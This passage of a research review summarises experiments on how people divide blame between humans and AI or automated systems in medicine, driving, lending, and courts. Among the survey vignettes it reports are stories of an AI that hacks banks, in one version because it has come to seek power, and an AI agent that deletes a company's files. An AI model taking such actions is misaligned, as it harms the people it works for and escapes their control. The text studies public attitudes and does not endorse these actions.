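The researchers varied whether the driver had active help, not whether the driver followed or rejected it, so the result only partly contradicts the one for judges. The roles also differ. A driving assistant supplies information a driver may not have time to gather, whereas a judge who adopts a recommendation appears to hand over the work the public appointed a judge to do. Respondents in the drunk-driving study resented judges who appeared to do this.

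### Doctors and the unusual dose

A doctor's decision can agree with the AI, with normal practice, with both or with neither. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested all four combinations in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. In their scenario, an AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 milligrams every three weeks or five times as much. The doctor accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient in every version.

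All four stories therefore belong to the two harmful cases in the strike example. The doctor either follows wrong advice or rejects right advice, and gives either a standard or an unusual dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision. This rating measures judgements of fault rather than blame, and a higher rating is better for the doctor. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story, which left 1,356. The results were similar with everyone included.

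Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table rearranges both papers' averages by the dose the patient received.

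| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Americans, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale. Its confidence intervals fit 6.07.)

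In 2020, Americans rated the doctor 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI agreed with the doctor's decision, whichever dose the patient received. They rated the doctor another 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose, whether or not the AI agreed. Normal practice therefore affects how people judge the doctor, but it does not explain the effect of the advice. Even when two doctors had given the same dose, people thought the one who followed advice that turned out to be wrong was more reasonable than the one who overruled advice that turned out to be right.

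The two effects explain why rejecting the AI's advice lowers a doctor's score more when the advice is standard. A doctor who rejects standard advice goes against both the AI and normal practice, and scores 1.90 points lower than one who accepts it (*d* = 1.14). A doctor who receives unusual advice has to go against one or the other. Rejecting it lowers the score by 1.22 points for overruling the AI but raises it by 0.68 for giving the standard dose, a net drop of 0.54 points (*d* = 0.31).

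Most people seem to weigh both the AI's advice and normal practice. The same averages could have come from two groups, one that cares only about the AI and another that cares only about normal practice, but ratings would then have clustered at two levels when the AI recommended the unusual dose and the doctor accepted it. They did not, and 77% of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the middle of the scale.

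The American part of the 2023 study found the same pattern, with smaller effects. Agreement with the AI raised ratings by 0.42 points, about a third of the 2020 effect, and choosing the standard dose raised them by 0.29. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the ratings for accepting and rejecting its advice were statistically equivalent. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the pattern held up over time, but the size of the effects would also matter to a doctor.

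Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as its use became more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual. The smaller effect in 2023 does not support that prediction, though differences between the two samples could have hidden a change in attitudes.

German adults gave the AI's agreement less weight than Americans did, about 0.2 points on average, while German physicians gave it about 0.5 points. The physicians considered the unusual dose as reasonable as the standard one if the AI had backed it, and they objected mainly to a doctor who chose the unusual dose against the AI's advice. This result is tentative because only about 60 physicians judged each story, but it does not suggest that medical experts are more hostile to AI advice than the public is.

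Tobia and colleagues conclude from the high ratings for following wrong advice that people may not be strongly averse to medical AI. Their reaction depends on the decision, though. In the life-support experiments described earlier, an AI's recommendation lowered approval even when a doctor had the final say.

Every doctor in these stories has an AI adviser, so we can't compare them with doctors who decide alone. The difference in blame between following and rejecting the advice could therefore mean that doctors are blamed less when the AI agrees with them, more when it disagrees, or both.

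### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) included the missing comparison in a study about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case, and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other, which delayed treatment and led to that patient's death.

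The researchers assigned each participant to one of five conditions. One did not mention AI. In the others, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. The table shows the results Brown University reports for the brain bleed.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
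| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and they learned its error rate | One-third |
| It found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row. When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient was about 17 points higher than in the version without AI. If the five groups were of similar size, that difference is far too large to be due to chance. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was about 6 points lower than without AI, which could be due to chance (a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 2). So the AI's disagreement with the radiologist clearly made participants more likely to side with the patient, while its agreement by itself reduced that likelihood little or not at all.

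Agreeing with the AI protected the radiologist much more when participants knew the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans cleared by the AI that contain the abnormality. Only a third of participants then sided with the patient, compared with 56% in the version without AI. Bernstein thinks that people often treat AI as magic that never makes mistakes, and that knowing its error rates corrects this. He says people then have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict an AI, but the one-third figure comes from cases where the radiologist agreed with it.

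The error rate may also have changed how hard participants thought the bleed was to see. If a system built to find bleeds sometimes misses them, a careful human could have missed this one too. When the AI finds the bleed, participants learn that it was detectable. In the path model, the AI's result is therefore evidence about the radiologist's capacity to prevent the harm. Participants could have reacted as they did without thinking that the radiologist ought to obey the AI.

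That explanation is incomplete, because the penalty also depends on how the radiologist works. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal. The patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it.

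When the case described one reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when it described two. The latter is close to the 56% in the 2025 version without AI, although comparing separate experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within one. The AI found the bleed in both the one-reading and two-reading versions, so the second reading did not make the bleed seem harder to see.

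*Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, whereas a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. The first explanation is plausible, but the second fits poorly when the radiologist has just overruled the AI. Participants more likely asked whether the radiologist had taken enough care, and counted a first reading without the AI as evidence of an independent professional opinion. A stricter juror might have objected that the radiologist had two chances to find the bleed and missed it both times. The study leaves open whether a second reading also helps when the AI has missed the abnormality too, as the medical news outlet AJMC (2026) points out.

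### Why rejecting advice costs a radiologist more than a judge

There is only weak evidence that following bad AI advice protects people from blame. Judges got no protection. Radiologists were blamed much less, but only when participants knew how often the AI missed things. Drivers with an active assistant were held less responsible, though an ordinary device may have reduced their responsibility nearly as much. In the chemotherapy stories, doctors who followed the AI were clearly blamed less than those who rejected it, but the stories didn't include a doctor who decided alone, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from following the AI reducing blame.

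Radiologists who rejected good advice faced far more criticism, while judges who did so received at most a few points of extra blame. Normal practice cannot account for this difference, because both studies held the human's decision fixed and changed only the advice. Finding a bleed was the radiologist's job in every version of one story, and the judge granted probation in every version of the other.

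A more likely explanation is that the two advisers provide different kinds of evidence. A bleed is already visible on the scan, so an AI that finds it shows that the radiologist could have found it too. A risk score only estimates what a defendant may do. If the defendant kills someone, the score looks correct in hindsight, but it does not prove that the judge could have known. People who distrust experts can dismiss a correct forecast as a lucky guess more easily than they can dismiss blood on a scan. Judges also have a duty to reach their own conclusions, so overruling the score can look like doing the job properly.

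The studies differ in other ways that could also matter. Participants in the radiology study gave a yes-or-no verdict on a professional's conduct, while those in the drunk-driving study rated blame on a scale. The radiologist also missed the bleed personally, whereas the judge's decision led to a death only through the defendant's own crime. A better test would keep the profession and the question the same and change only the kind of advice. For example, a program could warn the judge about an overlooked conviction in the defendant's file in one version and give only a high risk score in another.

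The same distinction would apply to the officer deciding whether to strike the house. Software might report two children in the drone footage, or estimate a 70% chance that the occupants are civilians. If the explanation is right, an officer who ignored the report of children would face much more blame than one who ignored the estimate, because anyone could later see the children in the footage.

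## How is blame divided when a human and a machine both contributed to the harm?

People mostly blame whoever did something wrong, and breaking a rule adds about as much blame for a machine as for a human. Which of the two is human matters more when both made a mistake or when nobody can tell who did, and the human then usually gets the larger share. This does not prove that people blame humans more for working with machines. In some of these experiments, participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame, so a larger share for the human may only mean that the machine received less.

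### When only one of them makes a mistake

Meier and colleagues found that breaking a norm increased blame by a similar amount for humans and machines. In their three studies, with 628 participants in total, a human and a machine both contributed to a harm and neither supervised the other.

The third study found a compensatory pattern, in which more blame for one agent went with less blame for the other. Suppose a soldier and an autonomous weapon both contribute to a civilian's death, but only the weapon breaks the rules of engagement. Under this pattern, people would blame the soldier less than if the weapon had followed the rules. A human's mistake also reduced blame for the machine, at least as much as a machine's mistake reduced blame for the human.

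In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and their colleagues measured how much a mistake affects blame. (The 2018 paper *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, mentioned earlier, is a draft of this one.) In their stories, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers, while the standby driver watches and can override. Either can be a human or a machine. Some real cars drive themselves while a human stands by, and others leave the driving to a human but can take over in an emergency.

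In one kind of crash, the main driver is on a safe course until the standby driver takes over and swerves into a pedestrian. Participants rated each driver on 100-point scales for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together. The driver that made the mistake scored 64 points higher than the other driver in the first experiment and 58 points higher in the second. Whether a driver was a human or a machine changed the score by only 2 or 3 points.

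### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In the other kind of crash, the main driver heads straight for the pedestrian and the standby driver fails to swerve. Both have made a mistake, and participants gave the human a higher rating than the machine in all five experiments, though the gap varied widely.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with two drivers, in every combination | 786 | 16.9 |
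| Cars shared by a human and a machine | 382 | 17.5 |
| Same cars, but the choice is between killing five people and killing one | 389 | 3.6 |
| Crash described in a realistic newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| Newspaper article again, with a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

All five differences are statistically significant, but the smallest, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 4 points, comes from the sample that best represents the American public. The last experiment repeated the one before it with a different sample, so the drop from 10.7 points probably came from the change in participants. Americans in general may blame the driver only slightly more than the car.

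Awad and Levine attribute the gap to the machine's lower rating when it shares the car with a human. When both drivers were machines, participants gave them 68 points. A machine that made the same mistake got 57 points if it was driving with a human on standby, and 53 if it was on standby for a human driver. In the second experiment, a machine got 76 points when it was the only driver of a fully automated car, and 60 and 49 when it shared control.

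It is less clear why a human's mistake should reduce the blame on the machine. The paper cites earlier research in which people preferred to explain events by someone's voluntary action rather than a physical cause. People may see a car's software as somewhere between the two. If so, they may treat it as an agent when it is the only driver, but as part of the equipment when there is a human to blame.

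### Crashes where people blame the machine more

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers. In two experiments, with 198 and 317 participants, people read several stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. Each participant read only about machine drivers or only about human drivers. The situations were either simple or complex, with more for the driver to handle in the complex ones. The second experiment added novel situations, such as having to cross a central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle.

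Participants blamed machines more than humans in both experiments, although the second was inconclusive for simple situations. The difficulty of the situation affected blame far more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. In the second experiment, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for a mistake in a simple situation, 61 in a novel one and 47 in a complex one.

Participants' expectations of machines do not easily explain why they blamed machines more. They thought machines were more likely than humans to make a mistake, and they rated the same situations as harder for machines. In the path model, an agent less able to prevent a harm should get less blame. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard before letting them drive, but their data cannot confirm this.

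This result points in the opposite direction from the one for shared cars, but the two can be reconciled. Each story in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* has a single driver, human or machine, so when the machine drives, no human driver's mistake can draw blame away from it. People may well judge a machine more harshly than a human when each drives alone, and less harshly when they drive together and both make mistakes.

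Liu and Du (2022) studied cars in which a human and a machine share control, but they compared crashes caused by the automation with crashes caused by the human. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, a press release about the research, participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer when the automation had caused the crash. This is unsurprising, since people usually blame whoever caused an accident.

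Other results are better evidence of a bias against machines. Whether the victim was injured or killed, participants judged the crash more severe and less acceptable when the automation had caused it, and wanted the victim to receive more compensation. Liu and Du attribute this to the stronger negative feelings that such crashes provoke, which fits Alicke's view that an early emotional reaction affects blame. Only one party causes each crash in their study, so it does not contradict the finding about crashes in which both make a mistake.

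### Swapping the one who instructs and the one who acts

The human and the machine usually have different jobs in these stories, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the job from the effect of being human. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* addresses this by swapping the roles. In some versions of its bank-hacking story, one agent tells the other to make money by hacking banks. In others, the first agent only asks for money, and the second decides to get it by hacking. Participants rated each agent separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

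| Story | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack banks | Human: 87 | AI: 47 |
| AI tells human to hack banks | AI: 57 | Human: 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | Human: 50 | AI: 74 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | AI: 25 | Human: 94 |

When the instructor orders the crime, participants blame the human more, whether the human is the instructor or the hacker. When the hacker chooses the crime, the hacker gets more blame. But in every role, a human gets 20 to 40 points more blame than an AI that does the same thing.

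The paper's explanation is autonomy. A human who receives a criminal order can refuse it, so carrying it out suggests that the human shares the criminal aim. An AI that carries out the same order looks more like a tool under someone's control, and much of the blame shifts to the person who gave the order. Participants still gave the obedient AI 47 points, which is high if they saw it only as a tool.

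In another version, the AI chooses the goal as well as the method, because it has come to seek power and needs money. The human's blame was 49 points, almost the same as when the human had asked for money. The large drop, from 87 to 50, came when the human made that innocent request instead of ordering a crime. This drop therefore reflects what the human wanted at least as much as how much freedom the AI had.

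The swapped stories came from a later experiment than the originals, with participants about seven years older on average. Differences between the samples could explain some of the gap between humans and AI, though probably not 20 to 40 points. The ratings show that people blame a human more than an AI in the same role. But no version had two humans, so the ratings don't show whether the human would get more or less blame with a human partner.

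### A lending team in which nobody knows who made the mistake

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-human teams with all-human teams in four studies with 1,801 participants. In the story, a bank employee assesses loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit later finds that the team is responsible for an error, but nothing in the story indicates which member made it.

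Participants used a slider to divide 100 points of responsibility between the employee and the partner. In some versions they read about someone else, and in others they imagined being the employee. The table shows how many points went to the employee.

| Error and point of view | Paired with a colleague | Paired with an AI | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, participant as employee (first study) | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
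| Falsified financial information, someone else | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers, someone else | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| Loans too large to repay, participant as employee | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| Discrimination, someone else (fourth study) | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination, participant as employee (fourth study) | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |

The employee's share of the blame was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner. The paper gives two different averages for the falsification story, which put the gap there at either 13 or 14 points, and the reported *d* fits 13. People imagining themselves as the employee also took a larger share, though they may feel differently after making a real decision.

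The seriousness of the error made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence about lethal decisions, because the two errors compared, falsifying a client's finances and mixing up file numbers, differ in kind as well as severity, and nobody dies in either story.

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as limited by its programming and its role at work, and so treat the human as the one with real discretion. They tested this in the second study with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate judgement. After dividing the responsibility, participants used similar sliders to say which team member had more autonomy, such as freedom in planning and doing the work.

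An AI partner raised the employee's autonomy score by 17.6 points. Among people who read about the same kind of partner, each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.30 more points of responsibility. Multiplying these two numbers gives 5.3 points of responsibility (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.9), or about 44% of the total effect of 12.2 points. The other 6.8 or so points remain unexplained.

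Perceived autonomy is a plausible reason, but this analysis cannot establish it as the cause because the researchers randomly assigned only the partner and did not separately manipulate how autonomous the employee seemed. Participants had just moved one slider towards the employee or the partner and may have moved the next in the same direction to be consistent. Researchers could test this better by telling some participants that the bank requires the employee to accept the AI's assessments, then checking whether the employee's share falls.

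In the fourth study, how much of a mind participants saw in their partner did not explain the effect. Participants rated their AI or human partner from 1 to 7 on abilities such as telling right from wrong and making plans. The AI scored about 3.6 and the human between 4.6 and 5.0, so participants clearly saw less of a mind in the AI. But those who saw more of a mind in their partner did not reliably assign that partner more of the responsibility.

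That seems to conflict with Joo, who found that people blame an AI more when they see more of a mind in it. But the study did not test the two mediators equally well. The autonomy questions, like the responsibility questions, used a slider to compare the two team members. The mind questions asked only about the partner, on a different kind of scale, which makes the answers less likely to correlate with the responsibility ratings. The null result is evidence against a strong effect of mind perception in this setting, but it does not show that, of the two, only autonomy matters.

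None of the four studies was preregistered. Preregistration means publishing the planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. The lack of preregistration is a minor concern for the main effect, because that effect appeared in all four studies and was highly significant in the last three. It matters more for the autonomy result, which comes from a single study.

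### Why a slider cannot show whether blame rose or fell

When participants use a slider to divide blame between a human employee and a partner, the two shares always add up to 100. A larger share for the employee may therefore mean that participants blame the employee more or that they blame the partner less. Suppose that participants first rated the employee and the partner separately, from 0 to 100, and then set the slider in proportion to those ratings. The numbers in this example are invented.

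| Version | Employee | Partner | Employee's share on the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a colleague | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| With an AI, employee blamed more | 80 | 40 | 67 |
| With an AI, employee blamed the same | 60 | 30 | 67 |
| With an AI, employee blamed less | 40 | 20 | 67 |

The slider moves from 50 to 67 in all three AI versions, even though blame on the employee rises by 20 points in one, stays the same in another and falls by 20 in the third. Researchers could calculate the shares from the separate ratings, but could not recover the ratings from the shares alone.

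The slider's design also partly explains the result with the two colleagues. Nothing in the story distinguishes them, so observers have no reason to hold either more responsible, and the average should be close to 50. It was between 51 and 55. Nyilasy and colleagues show that observers give the human nearly twice as much responsibility as the AI when the cause is unclear, but not that working with an AI makes people blame the human more than they otherwise would.

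The car experiments suggest that when people assign a human a larger share of the blame, they may not be blaming the human more. Awad and Levine used separate ratings for the driver and the machine, and found that the gap came from lower blame on the machine. If participants had divided blame between the two on a slider, the same judgements would have looked like a shift of blame onto the driver. The lending result could have the same explanation, with participants blaming the employee as much as they would have without the AI, and blaming the AI less than a human colleague.

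If participants had to divide a fixed total of blame, blaming one agent more would automatically mean blaming the other less, so the compensatory pattern that Meier and colleagues describe is evidence about moral judgement only if participants were free to blame both agents fully. Other experiments with separate ratings give mixed results on whether blame shifts between agents. The judge in the drunk-driving story received no less blame when respondents also blamed the algorithm. In the triage story in *In the loop, out of sync*, taking the nurse out of the loop left the AI's ratings unchanged, so the nurse's responsibility did not simply pass to the machine.

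Sometimes, though, people behave as if they had a fixed amount of blame to divide. In another version of the bank-hacking story, the human only asks for money, and the AI has two parts, a language model that plans the crime and a tool that carries it out. Participants could rate everyone as high as they liked, but they gave the human 28 points, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI. They gave the two parts 70 and 79 points. When the human had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI did not significantly change the human's blame.

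This is one of the few results in which a change to the machine alone seems to lower blame on the human. It comes from comparing two separate experiments, so it needs a replication that randomly assigns people to read about one AI or two. If the result replicates, a company could make its staff look less blameworthy just by describing its software as several systems instead of one.

Separate ratings have weaknesses too. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), which compares blame for authorities and their subordinates, warns that people who rate two agents together may compare them. Participants who read about only one agent might blame it more because they have no other agent to blame. An average can also hide a change in how blame is divided, as it did for the general and pilot in Kneer and Christen's war story.

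A fixed total is still the right measure for some purposes. Nguyen and colleagues explain that some American courts make defendants pay only for their own share of the fault. If jurors raise one defendant's share of a $100,000 loss from 50% to 65%, that defendant owes $15,000 more, even if the jurors' condemnation is no stronger.

The choice of scale does not affect every finding. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed soldiers who caused harm more than soldiers who had handed their duties to an autonomous robot that caused the same harm. People also blamed drivers more than users of an autonomous vehicle. Both results held under different ways of measuring blame. But they compare doing a task with leaving it to a machine, so they don't show whether blame differs between having a machine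 partner and having a human one.

### Which features matter most?

Breaking a norm is the best predictor of who gets more of the blame. In the crashes where only one driver made a mistake, the mistake made a difference of around 60 points out of 100, and it hardly mattered whether that driver was human. The difference was only about 12 points when the "mistake" was to kill five people instead of one. The norm was less clear in that case because people disagree about whether a driver should swerve into one person to save five.

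Acting last matters much less by itself. When both drivers made a mistake, the standby driver, who had the last chance to prevent the crash, received between 7 points less and 2 points more blame than the main driver. In the bank-hacking story, a human who ordered the crime received 87 points and the AI that carried it out received 47. The last agent to act often gets the most blame because that agent also chose to do wrong, as when a standby driver swerves off a safe course.

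The power to stop the harm strongly affects blame when one party has none, as the triage experiment showed. It is less useful for explaining how people divide blame when both parties could have acted. In the crashes where both drivers failed, either could have saved the pedestrian, yet people still blamed the human more. They may think a human is freer than a machine to act differently, which would fit the autonomy ratings in the lending study. People also do not always adjust blame for what a person could realistically have done, as Beckers and colleagues found with distracted drivers.

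Whether an agent is human or a machine seems to affect blame more when the cause of the harm is unclear. When one driver is plainly at fault, people can blame that driver, whether it is human or a machine. When both are at fault, or an audit shows only that the team made an error, the facts don't identify a single culprit, and people tend to blame the human more. However, the gap in blame between driver and car was only 3.6 points in the dilemma about killing one person or five, so uncertainty about what a driver ought to have done does not seem to widen it. This is the least certain of the four predictors because none of these experiments kept the harm the same and changed only how much investigators knew about its cause.

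## Are makers, organisations and political leaders blamed when an AI-assisted decision does harm?

People readily blame the companies and leaders behind a machine, usually more than the machine itself. It is less clear whether blaming the machine reduces the blame they receive. It appears not to when participants rate each party separately, but when participants must divide a fixed total, as jurors often do with legal fault, part of a company's share can go to the machine. Very little of this evidence concerns political leaders.

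### Ministers, generals and weapon designers

In an early survey experiment, *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), Walsh found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapons were autonomous, and also held the designers responsible. But this is only one experiment, and it is more than a decade old.

Few later studies of war have measured blame for makers, organisations or political leaders. Zwald and colleagues asked about drone operators. Kneer and Christen asked about a general, but not about the government that sent him or the firm that built his aircraft.

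*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with 999 Americans in June 2022, tested whether a promise of accountability makes people more willing to use autonomous weapons. Participants read about a commander who could attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village with either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. In one version, officers in the chain of command had to minimise the risk to civilians and would be held accountable for any unlawful killing. Participants who read this were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than those who did not. But when the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one were about ten times as high as when the two were equally accurate.

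In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than for those caused by a remote-controlled one, and 55% thought the same of moral responsibility. Many people therefore expect something like a responsibility gap, but Kneer and Christen's participants had little trouble holding somebody responsible when judging a particular general and massacre. The findings are compatible, because the survey did not ask whom people would blame, and "harder to assign" may only mean that they expect more argument about who is responsible.

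*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that institutions create any gap in responsibility through deliberate or negligent choices, and warns that leaders may use a machine's output to insulate themselves morally. None of these studies tests whether this would work, because none includes a minister who defends a disastrous strike by pointing to the software. A test would compare that minister with one who points to human analysts.

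### The developer and the hospital

The evidence about companies is better. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three experiments with 1,153 Americans, who rated how much blame an AI system, its developer and its user deserved. The user in these stories is an organisation.

In the first experiment, a technology firm's AI rejects Taylor for a software developer job. The AI gives no reason, or the reason it gives is that she lacks experience or that she is a woman. In the second, a hospital's AI classes Taylor as a non-critical patient although she has had symptoms of a heart attack for three days. After eight hours in the waiting room, she either gets medication or dies. The third adds patients with symptoms of kidney failure and an AI that discriminates by race, because doctors may actually consider race in decisions about kidney disease.

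In these experiments, an ordinary reason from the AI made no overall difference to how much anyone was blamed, although advocates of explainable AI hope that giving reasons will make it easier to hold people responsible. A discriminatory reason and the patient's death both affected blame. The table shows how much of the variation in blame each change explains, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment.

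| Change in the story | AI system | Developer | Organisation using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given, hiring | No reliable effect | 17% | 8% |
| Reason given, first hospital experiment | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Reason given, second hospital experiment | No reliable effect | 7% | 1% |
| Patient dies, first hospital experiment | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Patient dies, second hospital experiment | 4% | 3% | 8% |

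Discrimination mainly increased blame on the developer, while a death mainly increased blame on the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. A developer can decide how the system reasons, and a hospital can decide whether to let it sort emergency patients. Blame on the AI hardly changed when it gave a sexist or racist reason, so people were not shifting blame from the AI to the developer.

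Participants also explained in writing why they had blamed the AI as much or as little as they did. The researchers sorted 993 of these explanations, some of which fitted more than one category:

- 417 pointed to the machine's part in the decision or called it blameworthy. These participants gave the AI 1.8 points more blame on the seven-point scale. They also gave the developer 0.3 points more, and the organisation about the same.
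- 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine, with comments such as "blame cannot be assigned to software". They gave the AI 1.4 points less.
- 443 stressed that humans had programmed the system. They gave the AI 1.0 points less and the developer 0.5 points more.
- 194 said that the organisation was to blame or that someone should have been overseeing the AI. They gave the organisation 0.4 points more and the developer 0.4 points less.

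Lima and colleagues conclude that blaming the AI did not shift blame away from developers. The first group supports this, but the comments are weak evidence about cause and effect, because someone who has just given the AI a high rating will naturally write that it is to blame. Some participants may also blame everyone more, which could hide a real shift. There is a hint of such a shift in a simpler sorting by keywords. In the first hospital experiment, people who didn't mention the developer or the hospital when explaining their rating of the AI blamed the AI more and the developer and hospital slightly less.

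The clearest trade-off in the comments is between the developer and the organisation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* found something similar when it added a developer to its bank-hacking story. Participants saw the developer as an important cause of the theft and the human user as less of a cause than before, but they did not reduce the AI's causal role. Perhaps people find it easier to trade one human's part in the harm against another's than against a machine's. However, participants rated causal responsibility, so the result may not carry over to blame.

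Every hospital in these experiments uses an AI, so the results show that people blame hospitals for what their software does, but not whether they would blame a hospital more if a nurse had made the same mistake.

### Does a humanlike machine make a better scapegoat?

Organisations sometimes blame their software when a decision does harm. Joo recalls that Stanford Medical Center's list for its first COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 included only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians, although many of them were treating patients on the front line. The leadership apologised and attributed the mistake to a "very complex" algorithm. Some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", while others carried signs saying they did not trust the leaders.

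Joo defines scapegoating as a reduction in one party's blame as blame moves to another. By this definition, people scapegoat the algorithm only if they blame it and also blame the hospital less.

In the first of Joo's three studies, 180 participants read about incidents based on real cases, such as a photo service labelling Black people as gorillas. They divided 100 points of responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. On average, the AI received 8 points, the programmer 40 and the company 35. Participants also rated how much of a mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale, and each one-point increase in that rating was associated with 3.8 more responsibility points for the AI and 3.0 fewer for the company. This was only a correlation, because Joo did not manipulate how much of a mind participants saw.

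The other two studies did vary how humanlike the AI was. In the second, some of the 163 participants read about a plainly described AI, while others read about "Tay", described as a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking, owns a dog and loves Star Wars. In the third, which had 101 participants, the humanlike AI was "Tony", described as playing the guitar and being able to make intentional decisions, and it showed violent videos to a three-year-old.

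| Study and scale | Blame on the AI: plain, humanlike | Blame on the company: plain, humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| Second: separate ratings from 1 to 7 | 2.4, 3.0 | 5.6, 6.0 |
| Third: shares of 100 points | 5.8, 10.2 | 29.5, 23.2 |

The AI received more blame in both studies when it seemed humanlike. The company's share of the blame fell in the third study, but its separate blame rating rose in the second, though not significantly. The 95% confidence interval for that change ran from a drop of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83. The second study therefore largely rules out scapegoating, at least in those stories.

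Expressing ratings as shares of a total can create the appearance of scapegoating. In the second study, the company's average rating rose by 0.4 points, but the AI's rose by more, so the company's share of the total would have fallen from 30.0% to 29.6%. The company would seem to have benefited, although participants had, if anything, become harsher towards it.

The 6-point fall in the third study is too large to come from this effect alone, but the evidence for it is fragile. Joo used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and the company's result just reached significance (p = 0.045). On the more usual two-sided test, p would be about 0.09 for both the company and the AI. Joo had not predicted which party would benefit, and the company was the only one of four whose share fell significantly. The AI's share rose by 4.4 points, less than the company lost, and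 the programmer's rose by 2.8, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Joo suggests that participants may find it harder to distinguish each party's role when they rate each one separately. That is possible, but if a company is blamed just as much when the machine is also blamed, the machine is not a scapegoat. By Joo's own definition, the second study is evidence against scapegoating, and the other two suggest it only when participants divide a fixed total of blame.

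### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

A fixed total is realistic in many American courts, and the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues examined what happens there when the machine drops out. Its 199 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each judged two of four stories:

- **Fake kidnapping:** fraudsters clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and deceive her husband.
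- **Weight-loss plan:** someone gives a friend an AI-written diet, and the friend, who has kidney problems, ignores its advice to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor puts an author's unpublished book into an AI system, which later reveals it.
- **Data loss:** an AI agent deletes a company's files after the manager of the server has ignored two emails recommending backups.

Participants judged each of their two stories in three rounds. They first divided the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. Then they learned that the AI could bear no legal fault, and divided all the fault among the other three. In the last round they learned two legal rules for turning fault into money, and divided the fault again while a calculator showed how much each party would owe.

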